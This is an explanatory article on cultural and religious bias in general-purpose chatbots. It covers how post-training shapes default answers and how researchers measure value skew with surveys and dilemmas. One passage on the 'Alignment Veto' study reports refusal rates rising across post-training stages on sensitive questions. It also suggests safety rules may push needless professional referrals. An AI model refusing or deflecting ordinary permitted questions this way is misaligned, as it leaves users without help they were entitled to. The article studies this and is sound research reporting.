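# Cultural and Religious Bias in the Answers of General-Purpose Chatbots

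## What a chatbot's default answer is

Cultural and religious bias in chatbots is a consistent tendency to favor some beliefs and ways of living over others in their answers. The chatbots in question are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people consult about spreadsheets and homework but also about grief, marriage, guilt and God. Computer scientists, psychologists and scholars of religion study this bias, and churches, companies and some dissatisfied users argue about it. They do not all mean the same thing by "bias", so some of their disagreement is only about the word.

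### Models, prompts and defaults

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of books, websites and forum posts, where it learns grammar, facts and much of what people have written about subjects such as fatherhood and forgiveness. They then teach it how to answer, using human or AI judgments and written principles, in a stage called post-training.

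A chatbot's default answer is what it says when neither the user nor the company deploying it has given it information or instructions about values. The language model inside a chatbot usually receives more text than the user typed. The company can put a system prompt before the conversation, with standing instructions that the user normally never sees. A Catholic publisher, for example, could use one to make every answer follow the Catechism. Users also add information, by mentioning their mosque in a question or through the preferences and memories that many chatbots store.

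A chatbot's default is a range of answers, because models pick among likely continuations partly at random. People who ask the same question get somewhat different answers, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model brings up prayer has to ask many times and count how often it does. The answers also depend on the question's wording and language. It is a judgment call whether a question typed in Arabic already carries information about the user's values.

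Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view" (Fortune, *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong*, 2026). Using such an average as the default would require choosing the weights. One vote per living person would give Christians and Muslims together more than half of the total, while one vote per ChatGPT user would give a different result. Some choices also have no midpoint, such as whether to suggest praying for one's father.

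OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains a different aim. CEFE-AI (2026), a consortium of universities that tests how AI systems represent the world's faiths, quotes the December 2025 version, in which the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". The two aims conflict because an assistant that gives a Zoroastrian humanity's average view nudges that person toward it.

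### One question, four framings

Suppose a user types "Should I forgive my father?" and nothing else.

A therapeutic answer includes questions about what the father did and how the user feels about it now. It presents forgiveness as optional, something a person may do for their own peace of mind, and as separate from getting back in touch, which may be unsafe. It suggests boundaries, an unsent letter, and perhaps a counselor, and it treats the user's own feelings as the deciding factor.

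A Christian answer begins with God's forgiveness of the user. The Lord's Prayer links being forgiven to forgiving others, and in Matthew's Gospel Jesus tells Peter to forgive far more than seven times, so forgiving is close to a duty. The commandment to honor father and mother also applies. Christians disagree about whether the father has to repent first, and a good answer would mention that. Help comes from prayer, scripture, a pastor or confession, and the goal is reconciliation with God and, if possible, with the father.

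From a Confucian standpoint, the question is wrongly framed because it treats parent and child as two parties to a dispute. The question should be how a son or daughter can show filial devotion, the respect and care a child owes a parent, when the parent has done wrong. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, recommend gentle protest and continued respect. But the child need not accept everything, and Mencius, the most influential of the early Confucians, held that feeling no resentment at a parent's grave fault is itself unfilial because it shows distance. The aim is a family in good order, and the user might turn to older relatives for help.

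An astrological answer is based on the birth charts of the user and their father. Many astrologers take the Sun or Saturn to represent the father. They might tell a user of about 29 that Saturn is returning to where it was when the user was born, so this is a natural time to resolve old issues with him. The chart and whoever can read it have authority, and the goal is to understand a pattern and act at the right moment.

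An answer's value framing is the set of resources, authorities and goals it treats as relevant. Answers with different framings can give the same advice, and all four answers could end by telling the user to write to the father. An answer can also mention religion without taking a religious framing. A therapeutic answer that adds a line about talking to clergy "if you are religious" is still therapeutic, so counting words is an unreliable way to measure framing. None of the four answers needs to contain an insult or a false statement, so a user who already shares an answer's framing will probably not notice it.

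The framings draw on traditions, which are shared ways of believing and living. Religious traditions such as Islam or Sikhism orient life around a god, gods or a sacred order, usually with rites, texts and a community. Secular traditions do not rely on the supernatural. The best known is humanism, which bases ethics on human reason and welfare. Esoteric traditions are practices such as astrology, tarot or ceremonial magic that claim hidden knowledge or knowledge reserved for initiates. These categories overlap, and their boundaries are disputed. Scholars disagree about whether Confucianism is a religion, many Catholics read their horoscopes, and many modern Pagans practice magic as part of their religion.

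People have opposite complaints about chatbots' defaults. An opinion piece on Fox News warned that AI unable to engage with Christianity will become "a tool of cultural flattening". *A Humanist Warning to OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, objected to uninvited religious language and asked for a setting that would allow "humanist, psychological, trauma-informed frameworks only". Each is one person's view, and neither measures how often chatbots behave as described.

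### Four things called bias

Cultural skew is the distance between the values a model expresses and those of a given population. To measure it, a researcher needs survey data from that population. A model that puts the user's independence well ahead of any obligation to a father may be close to the views Swedes report in surveys and far from those Pakistanis report. Skew therefore depends on the population used for comparison, and no model can be close to every population.

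Omissive bias is a model's regular failure to mention a perspective that would be relevant to the question, so identifying it requires a judgment about relevance. CEFE-AI's researchers based theirs on asking people. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that on questions about family, parenting and forgiveness, people expected religion in the answer 55% of the time and models mentioned it 10% of the time. On those numbers, the user with the difficult father would usually hear nothing about God. That people expect a perspective does not prove it belongs in the answer. OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* reports that the researchers decline to read the result as "evidence of anti-religious bias", though they think it fair to ask whether the behavior is intentional.

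Unequal treatment, or asymmetry, is a difference in how a model treats two traditions when only their names or places in the question are swapped. To test for it, a researcher asks about moving from one faith to another, asks again in the opposite direction, and compares how encouraging the two answers are. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes a study of this kind. Models were generally warmer about joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith or Sikhism than about leaving them, while the reverse was true for atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses.

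Misdescription means getting a tradition wrong by the standard of its own texts and scholars. For example, a chatbot that tells a Jewish user that Judaism demands forgiveness even for a father who has never apologized is presenting a common Christian idea as Jewish. In Jewish law, the duty to forgive arises mainly when the offender asks. Raza Merchant, who founded a chatbot for Shia Muslims called hyder.ai, made a similar complaint to Brown, saying that general-purpose systems have information about Islam but often lack the context "needed to answer a Shia Muslim accurately". Merchant has a competing product, and the article contains no count of errors, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the fault is.

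A model can have any one of these faults without the others. One that never mentions religion omits a lot, yet it would pass every test of swapped names because it treats every faith the same way. Another might mention religion exactly as often as people expect and still encourage converts to Catholicism more than people leaving it. A model could also be even-handed and forthcoming about every faith but wrong about who is exempt from fasting in Ramadan. Skew and omission can also occur separately. For example, a model may pick the same multiple-choice answers as the average Nigerian in a survey, then write three paragraphs about a father's betrayal without mentioning prayer.

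Correcting one kind of bias can introduce another. In a country where most people distrust atheists, a chatbot whose answers matched public opinion would also express distrust of atheists, which is unequal treatment. So the claim that a chatbot is or isn't biased against religion means little until we know which comparison it is based on.

### Two kinds of harm

People who work on fairness in machine learning distinguish allocational harm, in which a system denies someone a good such as a loan or a job, from representational harm, in which it erases or demeans a group. A program that screens job applications causes allocational harm if it marks down graduates of Islamic schools. A chatbot causes representational harm if it answers every question about mourning without mentioning religious practices such as saying the rosary or sitting shiva, the Jewish week of mourning.

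The harms from default answers are mostly representational. Omitting a tradition erases it, and misdescribing it or treating it unequally can demean it. But the distinction between representational and material harms is not firm. A chatbot that helps one couple write vows for a church wedding but refuses to help another write vows for a Pagan ceremony has denied the second couple a service. A widow who would have gone back to her congregation if the answer had mentioned it has also lost something more tangible than recognition. That kind of loss is very hard to prove because nobody can observe what she would have done after a different answer.

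In an interview with Brown, Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, suggested one reason to still take representational harm seriously. He argued that users trust a system more as they keep using it, and that this trust gives it more power to shape how they encounter beliefs, even if it never claims religious authority. If he is right, a slight bias over hundreds of conversations could matter more than one very bad answer. Helland was offering his expert opinion rather than reporting a measurement.

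### How many questions are at stake

In October 2026 OpenAI released an analysis of religion-related requests to ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that about 70 million requests a week concerned religion. Of these, 45% were about Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism (about 700,000 requests a week). The remaining 14% or so presumably covers other traditions and questions about religion in general. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* that OpenAI gave no separate figure for Pagan requests.

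These shares measure what people ask about, which may differ from what they believe. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* raises the possibility that some of them want to learn about somebody else's faith. The shares also don't match the size of each religion. Roughly one person in seven worldwide is Hindu, but only one request in twenty-five was about Hinduism. Much of the traffic is study. Some 22 million requests a week concerned religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and a similar number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". A chatbot could follow that rule perfectly and still mention God in every answer about a father, or in none of them.

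70 million is a small share of what people type into ChatGPT. By mid-2025, users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is at least 17.5 billion a week, of which 70 million would be 0.4%, or less if traffic has grown since.

But the count probably misses the cases where a default answer matters most. "Should I forgive my father?" contains no religious word, so it is unlikely to be among the 70 million. OpenAI's earlier *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, gives some idea of how common such questions are. It drew on 1.5 million conversations and classed 49% of messages as "Asking", which includes using ChatGPT as an advisor. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reported that relationships, feelings and personal reflection made up 1.9% of conversations.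 If the same share holds for messages, that is around 330 million a week at the mid-2025 rate, nearly five times the number of requests about religion.

Practical advice of every kind makes up a far larger share. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's leading use in October 2026, at 28.1% of requests. Many of those requests must concern things like boilers and exam revision, where cultural and religious traditions are not at stake. OpenAI's categories do not show how many of the rest touch on marriage, guilt or a death in the family.

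## How training produces a default

A chatbot can answer "Should I forgive my father?" the way a therapist would without anyone having decided that it should. That framing can enter at several stages of training, and developers watch some of them much more closely than others. Knowing which stage is responsible helps because rewriting the instructions for a few hundred raters costs much less than replacing the training text.

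### Where a framing can enter

A model first picks up framings from its training text. Much of that text is in English, and English-language advice on family quarrels probably mentions boundaries more often than filial devotion. Outsiders can only guess at the proportions, since most developers don't publish them.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. These come from paid writers, volunteers or, quite often, another chatbot. If the examples about family trouble keep recommending counseling, the model will learn to recommend it too, even if the developers only wanted to teach it to follow instructions.

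The next stage is preference training, in which raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any answer, and they adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The raters' convictions and the instructions they are given can affect the result. The reward model can also affect it, because developers build it from a language model that has already learned tendencies from its training text.

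Developers can also have a language model judge answers against written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec. Whoever writes the principles then has some of the influence that human raters would otherwise have.

Safety rules are another possible source of the default. A rule that rewards "talk to a professional" is easy to defend in a conversation about suicide, but a model may extend the advice to ordinary grief or guilt, where a priest or an aunt might help as much. This would explain why chatbots routinely suggest seeing a therapist, but it is an inference from how the training works. The closest experimental evidence is about models refusing requests rather than referring users to professionals.

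### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose a model answers the question about the father with a secular framing half the time and a religious one the other half, and 60% of raters prefer the secular answer. The odds in its favor are 60/40, or 1.5, so the reward gap between the two answers is ln(1.5), about 0.405.

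If training only maximized reward, the model would end up giving the secular answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage. They measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and multiply it by a number called beta. Let q be the old probability of the secular answer, p the new one and g the reward gap. Leaving out a constant, training maximizes

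g·p − beta·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + g/beta

With any number of possible answers, the same reasoning makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/beta).

With beta = 1, the odds of the secular answer go from 1 to 1.5, so the model gives it 60% of the time, matching the raters. With beta = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives the secular answer about 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. The result also depends on the starting point. If the model had begun with the secular answer only 20% of the time, it would end at 27% with beta = 1 and at about 94% with beta = 0.1.

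This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches the optimum and that the two answers differ only in framing. It also assumes that raters all judge quality on a single scale, with some error. The gap of 0.405 is the same whether every rater leans slightly toward the secular answer or 60% are firmly secular and 40% devout. In the second case, training treats a real disagreement about how to live as noise.

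Real training is messier than the theory. Thousands of unrelated prompts change the same parameters, so a model's answer about fathers may shift because raters liked tidy answers about spreadsheets. Developers also often stop training before it reaches the optimum. Some skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO has the same theoretical optimum as training with a reward model, but produces different results in practice.

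### Who the raters are

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models and score the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They asked for many of the conversations to be about the participants' values or a controversial topic.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small version of Meta's Llama fell seven places among those in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

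Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US sample as a whole was less satisfied than when 100 representative Americans did. A group of 100 white participants seemed to choose well for the population as a whole, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the top choice of US participants only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

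The participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The models are long out of date. More importantly, the researchers had people choose among finished models and did not train new ones on different groups' ratings, so they showed only that raters disagree. The claim that a more devout panel would produce a more devout chatbot is an inference, though a reasonable one given the Bradley-Terry arithmetic.

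### Models before and after post-training

Researchers can also compare a base model, which has had no post-training, with the chatbot made from it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this for nine small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 245 survey questions asked in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterward. They were also closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, by 0.3 points before post-training and 4.5 points afterward. Their fit with German and Australian opinion, relative to American opinion, did not change significantly.

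Those shifts are small, and the team couldn't tell which part of the training caused them because it worked with models that others had already trained. The training records show that human raters had judged answers for only one of the four chatbots at the center of the study and that OpenAI's GPT-4 had supplied the feedback for the other three, so "human preferences" describes the process only loosely. One set of example answers used in training was 99.9% English.

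Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train one of these chatbots, Starling. On 554 questions about countries taken from Reddit, the reward model scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States on average, and its ranking closely followed Gallup's polls of American adults. But Starling itself kept roughly the ranking its base model had. The researchers attribute this to how rarely such questions came up in preference training. If they are right, a biased reward model does little harm on topics that are absent from the training prompts, and its effect on advice about fathers depends on how many of those prompts resemble that question.

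More recent comparisons also found that post-training changes the values models express. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) used dilemmas in which a person's roles conflict. In its family dilemmas, OLMo 2, an open American model, based 37% of its choices on benevolence (care for people close to oneself) before post-training, 64% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% in its finished version. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that three base models gave a near-even mix of conservative and liberal answers to US political survey questions. Their post-trained versions answered more consistently, and much like strong Democrats.

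However, the direction of the shift depends on the model. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether models favour local customs or personal preferences, such as waiting for the host at an Indian dinner or starting while the food is hot. Post-training moved Llama a long way toward personal preference and the Chinese model Qwen slightly toward it, but moved Mistral and DeepSeek toward custom. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with about 95,000 survey respondents and found that post-training moved Qwen almost directly toward the human average but moved earlier Llama models in a quite different direction. Post-training therefore does not make all chatbots more individualistic.

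All of these studies show that something between the base model and the chatbot changed the answers. They can't identify what, because developers change the examples, the raters and the algorithm at the same time. Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that training text and reward signals together produce the values they found is an inference.

### Experiments that change the training

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who train models themselves and vary one thing at a time. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on different sets of example answers and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. One set consisted of real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points in one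 Llama model, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. A machine-written set, in which 67% of relevant answers were supportive, made the same model 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration. The creators of both sets intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions.

Preference training on two popular public datasets then changed these stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers mostly differed in style, so the raters' choices contained little information about values. The team then built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing stances. Training on these pairs with DPO could change a model's stances substantially, especially in a direction they already leaned. The older method, which uses an explicit reward model and a drift penalty, barely changed them, but lowering beta produced larger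 shifts, as the formula predicts. So the mechanism in the worked example is real, but it operates only when raters see a secular answer beside a religious one. How often that happens at the large companies is unknown.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the amplification directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, with the groups defined by party, education or religion (104 questions for religion). They then trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On questions the training had covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture. Supervised fine-tuning amplified the majority about as strongly as DPO did, although imitation should in theory reproduce the proportions. Amplification was weakest when training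 ended with reinforcement learning on the model's own sampled answers, and it mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

Some of these leanings were hard to remove. In a test on party politics, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples restored balance to a one-sided Llama model, but a balanced round of DPO changed it little. Liu and colleagues also found that a smaller model trained on another model's answers to ordinary tasks picked up that model's leaning, even though the tasks contained no explicit opinion questions. A company that trains on a rival's output may therefore adopt a default it did not choose.

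A reward model can carry over values from the base model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and those built on Google's Gemma to words about love and relationships. The researchers then trained reward models from both base models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training but did not close, and overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, so the base model matters even when the raters' choices are the same. One-word answers cannot test whether favoring "freedom" over "love" affects a chatbot's advice about a difficult father.

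Developers can also change a single value on purpose. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), fine-tuning on survey answers lowered a model's rating of one chosen value by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while its other values moved by about half a point or less. The models in these experiments are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and the tests mostly record opinions or ratings. The experiments show that examples, preference data and base models can each shift a model's values, but not how much each contributes to a default answer from ChatGPT or Claude.

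### Refusals and the language of the question

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) followed a large version of OLMo 3 through its post-training, using 29 sensitive survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa on subjects such as homosexuality and religious tolerance. The model refused 9.3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its other answers fit local opinion slightly better after DPO but didn't improve further after reinforcement learning, so the later stages mainly taught the model to decline. Referring someone to a therapist also avoids taking a position, so similar training might make referrals more common, but refusal counts can't confirm that.

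The influence of the original training text is the hardest to pin down. Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch on a different mix of languages, so they change the language of the question instead. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked World Values Survey questions in eight languages and compared the answers with opinion in ten countries. Using the local language instead of English improved the fit in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Zahraei and colleagues found the opposite for Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Nearly all of their 26 models matched local opinion less closely in these languages than in English. In Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on two-thirds of the questions, compared with under half in English. The two teams tested different languages and scored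 answers differently, so both results may hold. Weaker command of a language could also explain part of the poorer fit.

Both results show that language affects the values a model expresses. Neither team changed the training text to test whether the web's surplus of English causes the Western tilt. That explanation also fits poorly with the results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that handles Chinese well. Its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion, and its pattern of agreement across countries looked much like GPT-4's.

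## Cultural skew measured with surveys and dilemmas

A model's country of origin and training language are poor guides to the values it expresses, so researchers have to measure those values. To measure cultural skew, they usually give the model a questionnaire that people around the world have already answered and see whose answers are closest to the model's.

### From survey answers to a distance

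The usual source of survey data is the World Values Survey, an academic project that has interviewed large representative samples since 1981 and now covers about 120 countries and territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map the world's cultures. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis shows how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis shows how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

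The ten questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. Researchers first convert each answer into a number of standard deviations above or below the average respondent. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that account for most of the differences among people. The first two combinations, PC1 and PC2, become the axes after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret and a change of scale:

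horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. To place a model, researchers ask it the same ten questions and process its answers with the same human averages and weights. The model's skew relative to a country is the straight-line distance between their positions.

Suppose, with invented coordinates, that a chatbot lands at (3.0, 0.5). Country A, at (2.4, 1.3), differs by 0.6 and 0.8, so it is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 away. Country B, at (−1.0, −2.5), differs by 4 and 3, so it is 5 away. Country C, at (−2.0, 0.5), is also 5 away, but differs only on the horizontal axis. The distance alone doesn't show that the chatbot differs from people in Country B over both religion and personal freedom, while it gives religion about as much weight as people in Country C do and differs from them over personal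 freedom.

### Where the models land

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind, but it is now mostly of historical interest because its models are obsolete. It compared 107 countries and territories with five OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which the team added after its release in 2024. They told each model to answer as "an average human being", "a typical person" or something similar.

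All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya. The models consistently leaned toward self-expression, while their positions on the religious axis varied without a trend. A model that imitated an average human being well, as the prompt asked, would have landed near the middle of the map rather than near Finland, because the formulas above put the average respondent at about (0.4, 0).

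Tao and colleagues then tried what they call cultural prompting, telling the model that it was born in a particular country and lives there. This brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81%. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance to Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

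The lean toward self-expression also appears in models from other companies. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, including four Chinese ones and one built for Arabic speakers. Ten answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. Their scores ranged from 0.88 for a small Google model to 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28. On the religious axis, they ranged from −1.72 to 3.96.

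Some of these positions are so extreme that they lie outside the researchers' chart of countries. This is probably in part because a country's position averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree, which pulls it toward the middle, whereas a model can give the same extreme answer every time. Four of the 12 models always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 on how justifiable it is, which no country's average could match.

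Telling a model it has a particular job changes its answers less than one might expect. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Brennen and colleagues put the ten questions to five open models, assigning them 234 occupations, such as accountant, nurse and dancer. For most groups of occupations, the answers stayed near those of Protestant Europe. Answers given as auditors and cybersecurity staff moved toward the secular end, close to the region that contains China and Japan. Answers for jobs in religion and theology moved toward the traditional end, but only as far as the English-speaking countries, which suggests that the models associate clerics with American or British values rather than Egyptian ones. The team had no survey of real accountants or clerics, so the results show which values the models associate with a job but not whether those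 associations are wrong.

### More questions, languages and years

Ten questions cover little of a culture. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, whose results on the language of the question appeared earlier, used 144 questions and 66 countries. They had a model assign a percentage to every option, rather than pick one, and compared those percentages with a country's real ones. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and falls the further the model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match the country's. If half of the answers to a four-option question would have to move one step, the shift is 0.5 out of a possible 3, and the score is 0.83.

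DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. On a four-option question, the model was therefore off by about a third of a step for the first two countries and about two-thirds of a step for the last two. This gap looks much smaller than the distances on the map. Liu and colleagues also compared the model with the average of human opinion across countries, which is roughly what Sam Altman has said ChatGPT should reflect. That average was closer to most countries than DeepSeek-R1 was, and the exceptions were mainly rich countries.

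For China, naming the country in an English prompt and asking in Chinese without naming it each raised the average score across eight models from 0.812 to about 0.836. Doing both raised it to 0.859, so the effects of the two cues seem to be additive. The team also used 75 questions that appeared in each of the last three survey waves, which ran from 2005 to 2022. They found that models were closest to the most recent answers.

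### How much the wording matters

The main objection to these measurements is that a model may have no stable answer to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Without an instruction to choose, several GPT models almost never picked an option and usually explained that they had no opinions. Researchers had been getting around this by telling the models to choose, but the answers depended on how they did so. Trivial rewording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. The models' positions changed again when they could answer in free text.

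Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries, so the effect of a format change could be mistaken for a national difference.

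Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model favored some countries when forced to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. It may still have a leaning, since post-training teaches models to avoid taking sides. But users rarely force a chatbot to choose between nationalities, so the forced answers are a poor guide to what it tells them.

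Khan and colleagues were much more pessimistic about cultural prompting than Tao and colleagues. Models told to answer as people from a given country were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries were from each other, and still 1.94 times as far with an optimized prompt. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Tao and colleagues found that naming a country usually helps, while Khan and colleagues tested whether the resulting answers could pass for those of a human population and found that they couldn't. Their ratio may also be somewhat inflated, because country averages cluster in the middle, which a model's answers can't do when it picks one option per question.

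To quantify the noise, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread of each model's answers to a question across repeated runs to the spread across 30 wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1, meaning that noise exceeded the differences between models, in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

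Refusals also left two models without a position. Llama 3.1 did not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion, and the Arabic model did not answer questions about national pride. Cultures differ most on questions like these, and models with stricter safety training may be the hardest to place.

However, the ratio measures whether the survey can distinguish one model from another. If every model leaned the same way by the same amount, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio enormous, even though the shared lean would be real. The noise therefore does little to weaken the finding that models as a group favor self-expression. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction. Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern in politics. Rewording moved GPT-3.5 by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but the model stayed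 in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. It is therefore fairly safe to say which general region the models fall in, but not that a particular model is more Dutch than Swedish.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that the usual methods can overstate or understate how similar models are to people, depending on the setup. He recommends letting the model reason first, sampling dozens of answers, and checking whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in people. For example, a model could match the average human answers on both God and abortion without reproducing the correlation between them.

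### Advice about personal dilemmas

People rarely give chatbots questionnaires, a problem that better sampling doesn't solve. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire profiles with the replies they favored to 104 real queries, taken from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. It found that the questionnaires described the models' behavior badly. Survey results therefore need supporting evidence from the kind of advice users get.

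*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used ten dilemmas to test for cultural skew. In one, the eldest child of struggling parents has a chance to work abroad. In another, a family is already planning the user's wedding to someone the user feels nothing for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

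In the audit's main result, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the largest gap in Nigeria and a reversal in Japan. This result is unreliable because most of the figures for local values come from the wrong survey questions. The audit uses question 45 of the World Values Survey's latest wave to measure attitudes to divorce, but that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The question it uses for authority is about confidence in the government, the one for gender roles is about confidence in universities, and the one for obedience is about whether men make better business executives. Only the question on religion is correctly identified, and it covers two of the ten dilemmas.

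The audit's published figures fit the questions the survey actually asked. China ranks as the most deferential of the ten countries on "authority" and Mexico as the least, which makes sense if the question is about trust in government. Japan gets the highest possible score for accepting divorce, apparently because the score reflects Japanese respondents' dislike of greater respect for authority. Jeripity Venkata concludes from the Japanese reversal that models hold outdated stereotypes of Japan, but the audit can't support that conclusion with these baselines.

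The answers' scores don't depend on the survey. In English with no country named, which is close to a default answer, the three models averaged 4.23 out of 5. The other averages were as follows.

| Country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
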